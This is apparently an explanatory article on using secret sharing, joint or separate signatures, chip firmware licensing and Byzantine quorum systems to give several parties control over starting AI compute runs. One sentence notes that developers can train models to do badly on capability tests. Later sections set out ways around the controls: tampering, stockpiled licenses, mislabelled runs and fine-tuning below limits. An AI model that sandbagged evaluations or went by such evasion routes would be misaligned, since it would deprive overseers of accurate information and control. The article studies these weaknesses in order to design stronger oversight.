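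Williamson made the improvement in August 2026 using only Shannon's inequalities, in an argument constructed mainly with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol. The rule behind it can be illustrated with nine holders: three labs, three regulators and three courts. Each court has a list that pairs each lab with a different regulator, and no pair appears on two lists. A coalition may start compute if it includes a court and at least one member of each pair on that court's list. Under this rule, at least one lab or regulator needs a share at least twice as long as the key, and the nine shares together must be at least 15 times the key's length. The obvious formula mentions holders 21 times, so the smallest possible total is between 15 and 21 times the key's length.

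For larger versions of the rule, the longest share is at least n/6 + 1/2 times the length of the key. Proving a bound that grows faster than n will require tools beyond Shannon's inequalities. Nir's limit, by contrast, doubles with every two extra holders.

### How long shares get in the worst case

Researchers compare general methods by their *exponent*. A method has exponent *c* if its shares for the hardest rules with *n* holders are about 2^(cn) bits long for a one-bit key, ignoring factors that grow more slowly. The 1987 method has exponent 1. For the next three decades, the best known shares were about as large as the smallest formula or span program for the rule, and the exponent stayed at 1. In 2018, Liu and Vaikuntanathan lowered it to 0.994. This small improvement showed that 1 was not the limit, and others soon lowered the exponent further.

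| Year | Exponent, any scheme | Exponent, linear schemes |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1 | 1 |
| 2018 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| 2019 | 0.892 | 0.942 |
| 2020 | 0.637 | 0.762 |
| 2021 | 0.585 | 0.7576 |
| 2025 | no change | 0.7563 |
| August 2026 | 0.496 | 0.5 |
| September 2026 | 0.494 | 0.5 |

The 2021 figures come from *Upslices, Downslices, and Secret-Sharing with Complexity of 1.5^n* (Applebaum and Nir, 2021). The August 2026 figures come from Nir's paper, and the September figure comes from its revision, *Resolving the Worst-Case Complexity of Linear Secret Sharing* (Nir, 2026). There appears to have been no further improvement by December 2026.

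For linear schemes, the exponent of 1/2 cannot be lowered, because there are more rules than smaller matrices can describe. A matrix of zeros and ones with *N* rows needs at most *N* columns, so there are roughly 2^(*N*²) such matrices. The number of rules for *n* holders is more than 2 raised to the number of coalitions of size *n*/2, which is close to 2ⁿ. Each rule needs its own matrix, so *N*² must be at least close to 2ⁿ, and *N* at least close to 2^(*n*/2). This argument shows that almost every rule needs a matrix this large, but it does not identify a specific one. It also gives no useful bound for small groups. Seven holders have about 2⁴¹ possible rules, fewer than the 2⁴⁹ matrices with seven columns and only one row per holder.

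Nonlinear schemes can do slightly better. Applebaum and Nir had raised the possibility that both exponents would meet at 1/2, but Nir's result rules this out. The linear method produces the largest shares when minimal coalitions contain about half the holders. Nir therefore splits a rule into three parts. Linear schemes handle the small minimal coalitions and the large maximal unauthorized coalitions, and an older nonlinear scheme handles coalitions containing about 42 to 58 percent of the holders. Balancing the share sizes across the parts gave the exponent of 0.496.

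This advantage may not exist in practice. For 40 holders, lowering the exponent from 0.5 to 0.494 would shorten shares by about 15 percent if nothing else mattered. But the 0.494 result, unlike the linear limit, leaves out slower-growing factors, which could easily outweigh that saving.

Two AI models had a large part in the work. Nir asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for a plan to shorten linear shares, and a few rounds of prompting led to an exponent of 0.73. Nir then suggested specific techniques to that model and to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, copying text from one conversation to the other. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2/3 and then 1/2 with a complicated scheme for rules whose minimal coalitions all have the same size. Nir and the model simplified it in turn, and the simpler scheme with pads and masked copies came afterwards. Nir checked all the proofs by hand.

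The lower bounds leave open whether a dealer using linear methods could reduce the share size per field element by sharing many elements at once, in what is called a *multilinear* scheme. *Rank Measures and Exponential Lower Bounds for Multilinear Secret Sharing* (Khazaei, 2026) shows that even then, some explicit rules require shares that grow exponentially with the number of holders, relative to the length of the secret, over every finite field.

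For schemes of any kind, the best proven minimum share size grows in proportion to *n*, while the share size of the best known method grows like 2^(0.494n). Amos Beimel conjectured in 1996 that exponential growth is unavoidable, and the question is still open. *General versus linear secret sharing under statistical security* (Khazaei, 2026) shows that the smallest group for which nonlinear schemes help is five holders if the scheme may have a tiny chance of failing or leaking. If the guarantees must be exact, the smallest group size is unknown.

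### What this means for a compute key

The exponents sound forbidding, but a compute key would have few holders and a short secret. A key of 256 bits takes up 32 bytes, and a dealer can treat it as one element of a suitably large field. Nir's limit then gives the most that any holder would have to store under the worst possible rule:

| Holders | Field elements per holder, at most | Storage per holder |
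|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 288 bytes |
| 16 | 129 | about 4 kilobytes |
| 40 | 524,289 | about 17 megabytes |
| 64 | about 2.1 billion | about 69 gigabytes |

Storage is hardly a constraint for 40 holders, but preparing the shares would be laborious because the dealer would have to decide whether each of about a trillion coalitions is authorized.

Nobody would negotiate such a rule anyway. There are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 holders out of 40, and a rule could treat each of these coalitions differently. Writing down a typical rule would take at least 17 gigabytes, a thousand times the length of a share. A rule that fits in a treaty has a short formula, and when shares are built from that formula, each holder stores only 32 bytes for each time the formula mentions it. If a 40-party agreement named the court ten times, the court would store 320 bytes.

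Designers can therefore choose a rule for its political and security merits without worrying much about share size. If a share is too long for a holder's secure device, the holder can store it encrypted on an ordinary disk and keep only the encryption key in the device, though the share is then only as safe as the encryption.

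## Locks that use the rule without rebuilding the key

In the schemes described so far, an authorized coalition combines its shares and somebody sees the key. That is acceptable when the coalition needs the key only once. For example, if the key decrypts a set of model weights, the coalition has already decided to make those weights readable, and using the key again would reveal nothing more. But suppose the key signs weekly licenses, and L1, S1 and C send their shares to a computer at the lab, which rebuilds the key and signs one license. Whoever controls that computer can keep the key and sign every later license alone. The lab may promise to delete the key, but the state and the court can't check that no copy remains.

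Two designs avoid rebuilding the key. In *joint signing*, the holders use their shares to produce a signature together, and the key never exists in one place. In *separate signing*, each holder has its own complete key, and the chip checks whether the holders who signed satisfy the rule.

### Signing with shares

In *Do Not Trust in Numbers*, Alpos and Cachin (2023) implemented joint signing for general access structures. They adapted the Boneh-Lynn-Shacham (BLS) signature scheme, in which the signer converts the message into a number (in practice, a point on an elliptic curve) and raises it to the power of the private key.

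The shares from the earlier example show how this works. The key was 7, and the shares were 4 for each lab office, 9 for each state body, 5 for the court, and 3 and 2 for the allies. Suppose that a license converts to the number 2 and that the holders now multiply modulo 23, where the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps. The correct signature is 2⁷ = 128, which becomes 13. Three holders can produce it without knowing the 7:

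- L1 computes 2⁴ = 16
- S1 computes 2⁹ = 512, which becomes 6
- C computes 2⁵ = 32, which becomes 9

Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the product is 2¹⁸. The powers repeat every 11 steps, so this equals 2⁷, which is 13. Multiplying the numbers directly gives 16 × 6 × 9 = 864, which also becomes 13.

Next week's license converts to a different number. To sign it alone, someone who had seen this week's three pieces would have to work out the exponents behind them. Trial and error would find the exponents for numbers this small, but the scheme assumes that finding them is infeasible for the numbers used in practice.

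BLS uses elliptic curves on which anyone can test whether two pairs of points are linked by the same exponent, without learning the exponent. The chip runs this test on the finished signature with one public key. The holders can also run it on each piece, because every share has a public verification key. If S1 submits a false piece, the others can discard it and ask S2.

The chip can verify only that some authorized coalition signed. L2, S2, A1 and A2 would also have produced 13, so the signature cannot show whether the court approved.

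### A key that nobody has known

In the signing scheme that Alpos and Cachin tested, a trusted dealer creates the key, shares it and destroys the original. A dealer who kept a copy could sign alone. Alpos, whose doctoral thesis includes the work, sketches a way to do without the dealer but leaves the formal description for later. Under Alpos's sketch, each holder picks a random number and shares it under the agreed rule. They then each add up the shares they received, and the key is the sum of the random numbers.

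Suppose, for brevity, that only L1 and C contribute, and that they pick 3 and 4. Arithmetic on shares is again modulo 11.

| | L1 and L2, each | S1 and S2, each | C | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of L1's number, 3 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Shares of C's number, 4 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Sum: shares of the key, 7 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The bottom row contains the shares used above. Neither of the contributors, L1 and C, knows the key, but they could work it out together even though the start rule does not authorize them. The contributors should therefore form an authorized coalition, so that any group that includes all of them could sign anyway. The simplest choice is for all seven to contribute.

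A contributor could also deal inconsistent shares. If C gave A2 a 7 instead of an 8, coalitions that used the allies' shares would sign with the key 6, and chips would reject their licenses. The error might go unnoticed until the court was unavailable.

*Verifiable secret sharing* lets the holders detect this at the start. In the scheme Alpos uses, the dealer publishes commitments to the number being shared and to the random numbers used to split it. A commitment hides a value and prevents the dealer from changing it later. Holders can add or subtract committed values without opening them. Under the start rule, the court's share is the dealer's number minus the parts given to the lab and the state. The court combines the commitments in the same way and checks the result against its share. A holder whose share fails the check complains publicly, and the dealer must then reveal a valid share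 or drop out. The scheme assumes a broadcast channel that delivers complaints to everyone within a known time.

These commitments prevent cheating only while nobody can feasibly find the exponents behind them, and a large quantum computer could find them. *On Computational VSS for General Access Structures* (Atapoor, Baghery and colleagues, 2025) presents an alternative that can use hash functions, which turn data into short strings that are hard to reverse. This alternative works for every access structure that satisfies Q2, meaning that no two unauthorized coalitions together contain every holder.

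The start rule does not satisfy that condition, because it refuses both {S1, S2} and the coalition of the other five holders, which together include everyone. The combined rule also fails, because a qualifying rule must authorize at least one coalition from each of the 64 complementary pairs, and the combined rule authorizes only 53 coalitions. Designers who wanted hash-based shares for either rule would need a new proof, perhaps one that used only the 23 coalitions they suspect.

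The older commitments suit the start rule better. Alpos's proofs that the shares are consistent and secret do not need Q2. Q2 is needed only to guarantee that honest holders can always finish, and the start rule already lacks that guarantee against F1 and F2.

### What a general rule costs

To use Alpos and Cachin's software, an administrator writes the rule as a formula in a text file. The software turns the formula into a tree, to check whether a coalition is authorized, and a matrix, to calculate shares. Alpos and Cachin first ran a simple majority rule twice, once with Shamir's polynomials and once with a matrix. They then tried two more complicated rules at various sizes. One of these, with nine holders in two organizations, accepts any five holders, or two from each organization. The other, with 16 holders in a four-by-four grid, requires two full rows and two full columns, which is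 12 holders.

For the majority rule, the matrix was as fast as the polynomial except when rebuilding a secret, which took up to twice as long. Even then, rebuilding was about ten times faster than checking one share. Dealing was slower under the complicated rules because they need more shares and commitments, but checking each share was faster on average because their matrices contain many zeros.

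For joint signatures, the time to make or check one piece did not depend on the rule. Combining the pieces took longer under complicated rules, but always took less time than checking them one by one.

The benchmarks measured processor time on one machine and left out network delays. For institutions that sign once a week, the differences would be negligible compared with the time their officials take to decide. In an earlier version of the work, Alpos and Cachin (2022) concluded that general rules come "at no or insignificant extra cost" and are ready for practical deployment. The timings support the first claim, but the second is more doubtful for a compute key, because the signing scheme still relies on a dealer, and holders who distrust one another may not agree on one.

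### Letting the chip check the rule

Separate signing needs no dealer, because each holder generates an ordinary key pair and publishes the public key. The chip stores all seven public keys and the formula for the start rule.

When a license arrives, the chip checks the attached signatures, notes which holders have signed and evaluates the formula. A minimal coalition under the start rule has three or four members, so the chip checks three or four signatures instead of one.

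These locks use no shares, so share size no longer matters. The rule with four governments and three treaties needs only four ordinary keys here, whereas splitting a key under that rule requires some shares to be 1.5 times as long as the key. Separate signatures also show who signed, which the BLS signature hides. An inquiry could see, for example, that L2 approved a run and L1 did not.

A rule stored on the chip is only as safe as the chip. Joint signing builds the rule into the shares, but the chip still has to protect its one public key, because an attacker who replaced that key with one of their own could sign alone.

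As a compromise, one secure device can store the complete key and sign after checking the holders' approvals. Porechna (2026), in *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization*, compares all three approaches, mainly for companies that look after digital assets. When applied to compute licenses, the approaches differ as follows.

| | Joint signing | Separate signing | One device signs |
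|---|---|---|---|
| What the chip checks | one signature | several signatures and the rule | one signature |
| Who could sign alone | nobody, if there was no dealer | nobody, under the start rule | anyone who takes over the device |
| What the holders replace if the signature scheme changes | their shares and the signing procedure | their own keys, one holder at a time | the device's key and software |

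Porechna, who works for a company in the field, looked for a design that produces one ordinary signature, prevents anyone from signing alone, and allows the signature scheme to change without affecting the arrangement for shared approval. None of the surveyed designs did all three, though Porechna does not claim that such a design is impossible. A single ordinary signature matters most when the verifier cannot be changed, as with some blockchains. Designers of a new licensing system could program the chips to accept several signatures, so they have less reason to require a single one.

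### What happens when a license arrives

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licensing system that manufacturers could add to some existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Each license contains the identity number of one chip, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles. In Petrie's example, the allowance is 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

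The chip looks for a license when it starts up and whenever its allowance runs out. It accepts one only if:

1. the license names this chip
2. the license number is higher than any the chip has used before
3. the allowance is a sensible number
4. the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware.

The chip then records the license number so that nobody can use the license twice, and it counts down the allowance as it works. When the count reaches zero, the chip stops until it has another valid license.

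Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds, in case one regulator's key leaks. The start rule would change only the fourth check. The holders' joint key would replace the regulator's public key if they sign jointly, and the formula would replace it if they sign separately.

The firmware also makes the chip's manufacturer a holder, though the start rule does not mention it. The chip accepts any firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so the manufacturer, or a thief with its signing key, could install a version that ignores licenses. In effect, the rule is "the start rule, or the manufacturer alone". Designers could close this gap by making chips reject new firmware unless an authorized coalition has also signed it. However, two coalitions with no member in common, such as {L1, S1, C} and {L2, S2, A1, A2}, might then approve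 conflicting versions.

In the enclosure designed by Petrie and colleagues, the second processor, which they call a guarantee processor, would make these checks. It could require a license only for certain workloads, such as those above a compute limit, instead of counting every cycle. It could also block the chip unless the owner installed a firmware update about every three months. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase its secret keys and could also disable the chip permanently.

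Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a firmware prototype in about three months and a more robust version in six. Ansari is more cautious, rating licensing that builds on the security features of current commercial chips as "near-term" but saying that licensing able to resist a hostile state with physical access still requires research and development. Ansari rates multiparty control of training runs as "speculative", meaning that it is still a concept without a clear path to implementation. It is not yet known how much the approvals would delay the start of a run.

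The grade applies to the whole system. Alpos and Cachin had already shown that the cryptography for a general rule works, so most of the remaining work is designing the institutions and the chips. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years to become widespread.

### Finding a holder who sells a share

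A holder might sell its share. Deposits and penalties deter this only if investigators can identify the seller. In ordinary secret sharing, a buyer can hide the share inside a device that accepts the missing shares and outputs the key.

The two-of-three example from the start shows how investigators could identify the seller without opening such a device. They enter holder 1's share, then enter it again with 1 added. If the device contains holder 2's share, the output rises by 2, because holder 1's share is multiplied by 2 when those two holders combine their shares. If it contains holder 3's share, the multiplier is 7, so the output rises by 7.

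This test would not work with the shares for the start rule. The holders add those shares, so every multiplier is 1, and L1 and L2 have the same share anyway. *Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes for General Access Structures* (Farràs and Guiot, 2025) gives a scheme that makes tracing possible for any rule. Investigators can trace a device to at least one of the corrupt holders who built it, just by entering shares and observing the output. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) independently extended tracing to general rules. It considers devices that need only tell two possible secrets apart, rather than rebuild the whole secret, as *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) explains.

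Tracing can conflict with verifiable sharing. Investigators may need to enter dummy shares, but if the dealer has published enough information for anyone to check a share, the device can detect the dummies and refuse to answer. In *TSS-PV*, Luong, Park and colleagues (2025) call this the "Provenance Paradox" and propose a scheme intended to provide both tracing and verifiable sharing.

These methods suit a decryption key for model weights. They cannot identify the sellers if an authorized coalition rebuilds the key and sells it, because every authorized coalition rebuilds the same key. Identifying a seller is simpler with separate signing, because if L1 sells its signing key, every license the buyer signs with it carries L1's signature. L1 could still claim that an intruder stole the key, and neither a signature nor a traced share would disprove this.

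### If someone breaks the signature scheme

Shamir's guarantee holds against an adversary with unlimited computing power, but a compute lock as a whole has no such guarantee. The chip must store a public key, and an adversary with enough computing power could calculate the private key from it without any shares. Breaking the signature scheme behind a joint key therefore has the same effect as authorizing the empty coalition.

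| Guarantee | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| An unauthorized coalition's shares reveal nothing about a decryption key | information theory |
| The commitments Alpos uses do not reveal the number being shared | information theory |
| The dealer cannot deal inconsistent shares | the difficulty of finding exponents, or secure hash functions and commitments with Atapoor and colleagues' method |
| Investigators can trace a seller with Farràs and Guiot's 2025 scheme | information theory |
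| Nobody can forge a license | an unbroken signature scheme |
| Nobody can read encrypted weights without the key | an unbroken encryption scheme |

Recent events make it risky to treat any signature scheme as permanent. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that researchers testing unreleased AI models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected schemes. The weaknesses do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Even so, both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national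 security systems to speed up the same change and make their algorithms easier to replace.

Post-quantum designs can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. The attack did not affect any system in use.

The holders should therefore be able to replace their signature scheme, which is harder if they sign jointly. The BLS calculation works because multiplying the pieces adds the shares. SLH-DSA, one of the post-quantum standards, derives its secret values by hashing a seed, and hashing shares of a seed does not produce shares of the result. Porechna found no complete way to sign jointly with SLH-DSA without a dealer. Specialised threshold protocols exist for ML-DSA, another of the standards, but designers would have to adapt them to the start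 rule. If they sign separately, each holder can adopt either standard unchanged, once the chips can check it.

Separate signing also lets holders use different signature schemes, so that one mathematical discovery does not expose them all. If the designers divided three schemes among the holders in the same way as the three hardware suppliers, someone who broke only one scheme could not start compute. The chips could stop accepting that scheme, and the remaining holders could still sign.

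All of this depends on being able to update the chips. The off-switch design that Ansari describes puts signature-checking circuits throughout the chip and stores the public keys in permanent memory. That makes the keys hard to alter, but if someone broke the signature scheme, the owner would need new chips. Firmware is easier to update, provided the signature scheme that protects it has not also been broken.

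### Chips and workloads outside the rule

An access rule governs only the chips that enforce it. Petrie acknowledges that an attacker could physically tamper with a firmware lock, for example by interfering with the wires that carry the usage count or disabling the mechanism that halts the chip. Such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. A tamper-proof enclosure would protect better, though Petrie and colleagues expect early versions may have to compromise on security.

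Chips without the lock need no approval to run. These include chips already sold whose owners refuse the update and any chips from manufacturers outside the agreement. Petrie suggests that governments could require the update, or that owners who refuse it could lose their warranty or easy access to new chips. Owners who accept the lock might stockpile licenses and keep running their chips after the holders stop signing. To limit this, regulators could demand proof that a chip has used its old licenses before issuing more.

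Honest holders can also approve the wrong run. A license for 10¹⁵ clock cycles does not show what the chip will compute, so the holders rely on the lab's description. If L1 describes a dangerous training run as weather modelling, S1 and C may sign in good faith, and the start rule will be satisfied. A guarantee processor could check some claims, such as how much computing power training used. Verifying that a model lacks a dangerous ability would be much harder, because developers can train models to do badly on tests. Petrie and colleagues consider such verification a very difficult open problem.

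If the rule applies only above a compute limit, a lab may not need to mislead anyone to avoid it. Ansari notes that a developer can make a more capable model without a large new training run by fine-tuning an existing model, transferring abilities from a larger one, or spending more computing power when the model is used. A lab that did this would never send the holders a request to approve.

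## Byzantine quorum systems: holders who lie

If two authorized coalitions have no member in common, such as {L1, S1, C} and {L2, S2, A1, A2}, they could sign conflicting firmware updates, or one could sign an order to run a workload while the other signs an order to revoke it. This can happen even if nobody lies, because each coalition may not know what the other has done.

If the two coalitions shared an honest member, that holder could prevent the contradiction by refusing to sign the second order, but a corrupt member could sign both. Computer scientists call such a participant *Byzantine*, after a 1982 paper about generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors. A Byzantine holder may lie, stay silent or tell different parties different things.

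### When contradictory orders matter

Some uses of a key, such as decrypting model weights, have no opposite action. For a single unlocking like this, designers need only safety and availability.

Licenses, by contrast, can let a lab use the same compute allowance twice. Suppose an agreement gives the lab one allowance for the quarter, to use at either of two data centres. If one coalition signs the whole allowance over to one data centre and another coalition signs it over to the other, the lab can use the full amount at both. A chip can reject a license number it has already used, but it has no record of the licenses that chips elsewhere have accepted.

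Revocation raises a similar problem. Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, consider servers that store signed certificates. A corrupt server cannot alter a certificate without breaking the signature, but it can ignore an update and keep serving the old version, so users never learn that a stolen key has been revoked. If a data centre asks the holders whether its license is still valid, a corrupt holder could likewise give an outdated answer.

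The designers can define a contradiction precisely by numbering the orders. Order 13 may revoke order 12, but there must not be two different versions of order 12. An honest holder therefore signs at most one order with each number.

### Quorums and the Q3 condition

A *quorum* is a coalition whose agreement is enough for a holder to treat a decision as made. For a given list of fail-prone sets, a *Byzantine quorum system* is a collection of quorums with two properties:

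- *Consistency*: for all quorums Q and Q′ and every fail-prone set F, Q ∩ Q′ ⊈ F. Whichever fail-prone set is corrupt, any two quorums still have an honest member in common.
- *Availability*, as before: for every fail-prone set F, there is a quorum Q with Q ∩ F = ∅.

Malkhi and Reiter call this version, which relies on signed data, a dissemination quorum system. Consistency prevents two versions of order 12, because an honest holder in both quorums would have had to sign both. Consistency also implies safety, because a quorum entirely inside a fail-prone set would violate consistency when paired with itself.

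A Byzantine quorum system exists exactly when Q3 holds, meaning that no three fail-prone sets together contain every holder. Malkhi and Reiter state this theorem just after proving a similar one and omit its proof, which is short.

*Without Q3, no system exists.* Suppose that F, F′ and F″ together contain every holder.

1. By availability, some quorum Q has no member in F, and some quorum Q′ has no member in F′.
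2. A holder who belongs to both quorums is outside F and outside F′, so that holder must be in F″.
3. Therefore Q ∩ Q′ ⊆ F″, which violates consistency.

*If Q3 holds, a system exists.* As in the construction for Q2, the quorums are the sets P \ F, one for each fail-prone set F, so availability holds. The overlap of P \ F and P \ F′ consists of everyone outside F ∪ F′. No fail-prone set F″ can contain that whole overlap, because F, F′ and F″ would then together contain every holder, which Q3 rules out.

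The theorem assumes that all holders share one list of fail-prone sets. *Symmetry all the way down* (Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same theorem, then gives each holder a separate list.

If any *f* of the *n* holders may be corrupt, three fail-prone sets can cover all the holders exactly when 3f ≥ n, so Q3 becomes n > 3f. Counting quorum members gives the same bound. Two quorums of *q* members share at least 2q − n holders, so 2q − n must be greater than *f*, and *q* can be at most n − f because *f* holders may stay silent. Both requirements can hold only if n > 3f.

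Seven holders can therefore tolerate any two liars, with quorums of at least five members. The 5-of-7 rule is a Byzantine quorum system for two liars because any two groups of five share at least three holders. It does not protect against F1, because the quorums {L1, L2, S1, S2, A1} and {L1, L2, S1, S2, A2} share only the four colluding holders.

### Why the seven holders fail

The example satisfies Q2 but not Q3. F1 contains the lab and the state, F2 adds the court, and F3 adds the allies, so the three sets together contain all seven holders. By the theorem, no rule for these holders can be both consistent and available.

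The quorums that availability calls for show what goes wrong. Each pair overlaps only in holders who might be corrupt together:

| Two quorums | Holders in both | Fail-prone set that contains them |
|---|---|---|
| {A1, A2, C} and {L1, L2, A1, A2} | A1, A2 | F3 |
| {A1, A2, C} and {L1, L2, S1, S2, C} | C | F2 |
| {L1, L2, A1, A2} and {L1, L2, S1, S2, C} | L1, L2 | F1 |

Suppose the court wants to stop a run and the lab wants to continue it. The allies sign "revoke" with the court and "run" with the lab, both as order 12. Every signature is valid, and the lab offices and the court have behaved honestly. If the holders sign separately, anyone who later compares the two orders can prove that the allies signed both, but a joint signature would hide this.

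The allies can also mislead a data centre by reporting an old order that is already signed. Suppose everyone has seen order 12, which says "run", and the allies and the court then sign order 13 to revoke it. A data centre asks L1, L2, A1 and A2 for the latest order. The lab offices truthfully report order 12, because nobody has sent them order 13, and the allies report order 12 too. The signatures on order 12 are genuine, so the data centre keeps running.

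The designers could give up some availability instead. Since each pair of quorums in the table fails, they can be available against only one of the three fail-prone sets. If they choose F3, they can tighten the start rule to

L1 and C and (S1 or S2).

L1 and the court are never in the same fail-prone set, so at least one of them is honest and will not sign two versions of an order. But either one can now stop all compute on its own.

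F1 and F2 each join two groups, and this collusion between groups makes the repair harder. Malkhi and Reiter describe servers divided into clusters, of which at most one is corrupt at a time, and show that four clusters are enough. The lab, the state, the allies and the court make four groups. If the designers feared collusion only within a group, each group could appoint one delegate, and any three delegates could form a quorum. Two such quorums would share at least two delegates from different groups, so at least one shared delegate would be honest.

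### An eighth holder

One way to restore Q3 is to add a holder that belongs to no fail-prone set. Call it N, for example a neutral inspectorate. F1, F2 and F3 no longer contain everyone, and the quorums become:

- {A1, A2, C, N}, everyone outside F1
- {L1, L2, A1, A2, N}, everyone outside F2
- {L1, L2, S1, S2, C, N}, everyone outside F3

Any two of them share N, so the allies can now help produce two versions of order 12 only if N also signs both.

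Designers could choose other quorums for the eight holders, but they could not avoid depending on N. Every quorum that can act without one of the three fail-prone sets must include it:

1. Let Q be a quorum with no member in F1, and let Q′ be a quorum with no member in F2.
2. Only A1, A2 and N are outside both F1 and F2, so Q ∩ Q′ ⊆ {A1, A2, N}.
3. By consistency, the overlap is not contained in F3, which is {A1, A2}. It must therefore include N, so both Q and Q′ include N.
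4. Now let Q″ be a quorum with no member in F3. Only C and N are outside both F1 and F3, and C belongs to F2. By the same reasoning, the overlap of Q and Q″ includes N.

If the members of any one fail-prone set refuse to sign, N can veto anything the others want to do. A quorum without N is possible, such as {L1, A1, C}, but it includes a member of each of the three fail-prone sets, so any of the three collusions can block it.

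If N is never corrupt, as assumed, the other seven holders are unnecessary, because the coalition {N} is a consistent and available quorum by itself. Fitzi and colleagues use the same fact in a protocol for joint computation. If the list has fewer than three fail-prone sets, Q3 implies that some party belongs to none of them, and the protocol lets that party do the calculation. N's signature already prevents contradictions, but negotiators may still want the other signatures for reasons of consent.

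Q3 still holds if the designers add {A1, N} and {A2, N} to the list, so N does not have to be beyond suspicion. The eighth holder could then be a third ally, as long as no more than two of the three allies would ever collude. But Q3 fails again if the court and N could collude, because {C, N}, F1 and F3 together cover all eight holders. The court and N could sign "revoke" with the two allies and "run" with the lab and the state. An agreement that let the court nominate the inspectorate's director would create this risk.

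### Joint computation and weaker requirements

Hirt and Maurer proved in 1997 that Q3 is also the condition for error-free joint computation when some parties may lie. They gave the adversary unlimited computing power, so it could forge ordinary digital signatures.

Three fail-prone sets that together cover all the holders cause difficulty. Suppose the holders form three camps, the lab, the state and the allies, and any one camp may be lying. The state reports an input of 1 to the lab, but the allies tell the lab that the state reported 0 to them. The lab can't tell which of them is lying.

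A broadcast channel prevents this trick because everyone hears the same message from the state. Q2 is therefore enough for parties who have such a channel and accept a tiny chance of error. Fitzi and colleagues show that parties who insist on no error need Q3 even with the channel. The seven holders satisfy Q2, so with a broadcast channel they could compute jointly despite liars. A meeting that all seven delegates attend might serve as the channel. An electronic bulletin board would need an operator who showed everyone the same page, so the holders would again have to find a trustworthy eighth party.

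When holders store and pass on signed orders, one honest holder in the overlap of two quorums is enough, because the reader can recognise the genuine order from that holder. Without signatures, the reader cannot tell the genuine order from one that corrupt holders have invented. Malkhi and Reiter therefore require the honest part of every overlap to be too large to fit inside any fail-prone set. This is possible exactly when no *four* fail-prone sets together contain every holder.

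| Task when some holders may lie | Sets that must not cover everyone | For a threshold | Seven holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing signed orders, with no limit on message delays | any three | n > 3f | fail |
| Storing unsigned orders, with no limit on message delays | any four | n > 4f | fail |
| Joint computation without error | any three | n > 3f | fail |
| Joint computation with broadcast and a tiny chance of error | any two | n > 2f | pass |

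Timing guarantees can also permit smaller quorums, a result that Gnan, Kapitza and Berger (2026), in *Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN*, credit to Bazzi in 1997. In Malkhi and Reiter's model, messages may take any length of time, so a reader cannot tell a corrupt holder who is silent from an honest one who is slow, and has to act once a single quorum has replied.

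For compute licenses, suppose every honest holder receives each message within a day and answers each question within another day. The coalition that revokes a license sends the order to all seven holders. A data centre asks all seven, waits a day and follows the newest order with valid signatures. One honest holder is then enough to pass on the revocation. If the data centre receives two versions of the same order, it can treat the license as revoked.

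This works only if the data centre's owner wants to know the answer. An owner who wanted to keep the data centre running could block the holders' replies, like any other "stop" message, so the licenses would still have to expire.

### From quorums to decisions

A quorum system prevents two contradictory decisions, but it does not ensure that the holders reach any decision. If some honest holders sign "run" as order 12 and others sign "revoke", both versions may fall short of a quorum, and the holders are then deadlocked because no honest holder will sign the other version. Consensus protocols avoid this deadlock by having holders vote in several rounds before a decision becomes final.

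Alpos and Cachin (2020), in *Consensus Beyond Thresholds*, adapted one such protocol, HotStuff, to general quorum systems. In its basic form it works as follows:

1. A leader proposes an order, and the honest holders vote for it if it does not conflict with an earlier commitment.
2. When a quorum has voted, the leader combines the votes into a certificate and sends it to everyone. The holders then vote again, three times in all.
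3. Before the third vote, each honest holder *locks* on the order. From then on, it will support a conflicting order only if it sees a certificate newer than the one that made it lock.
4. The third certificate makes the order final. If the leader is silent or obstructive, the holders time out and another leader takes over.

Suppose a quorum has made "run" final as order 12, and a later quorum produces the first certificate for "revoke" as order 12. By consistency, some honest holder belongs to both quorums. That holder had locked on "run", and no newer certificate existed to release the lock, so it could not have voted for "revoke". The "revoke" certificate therefore cannot exist. Because the proof uses only the overlap between quorums, it works for any Byzantine quorum system, not just for thresholds.

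Alpos and Cachin describe their software as the first implementation of Byzantine consensus with general quorums. They tested it with up to 40 servers and 32 clients in one data centre, with round-trip times under a millisecond. They sent empty requests in batches of 400 so that the overhead of checking quorums would stand out. One version counted votes, and the others evaluated the quorum rule as a formula or as a matrix like those used for sharing keys.

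With four servers and an ordinary three-of-four rule, counting handled 188,400 requests a second and the formula handled 179,300, about 5 percent fewer. The matrix handled 175,500 when only the servers used it and 167,800 when the clients did too. With 31 servers, counting handled 80,500 and the formula 78,700, while the matrix was about 35 percent slower than counting when only the servers used it.

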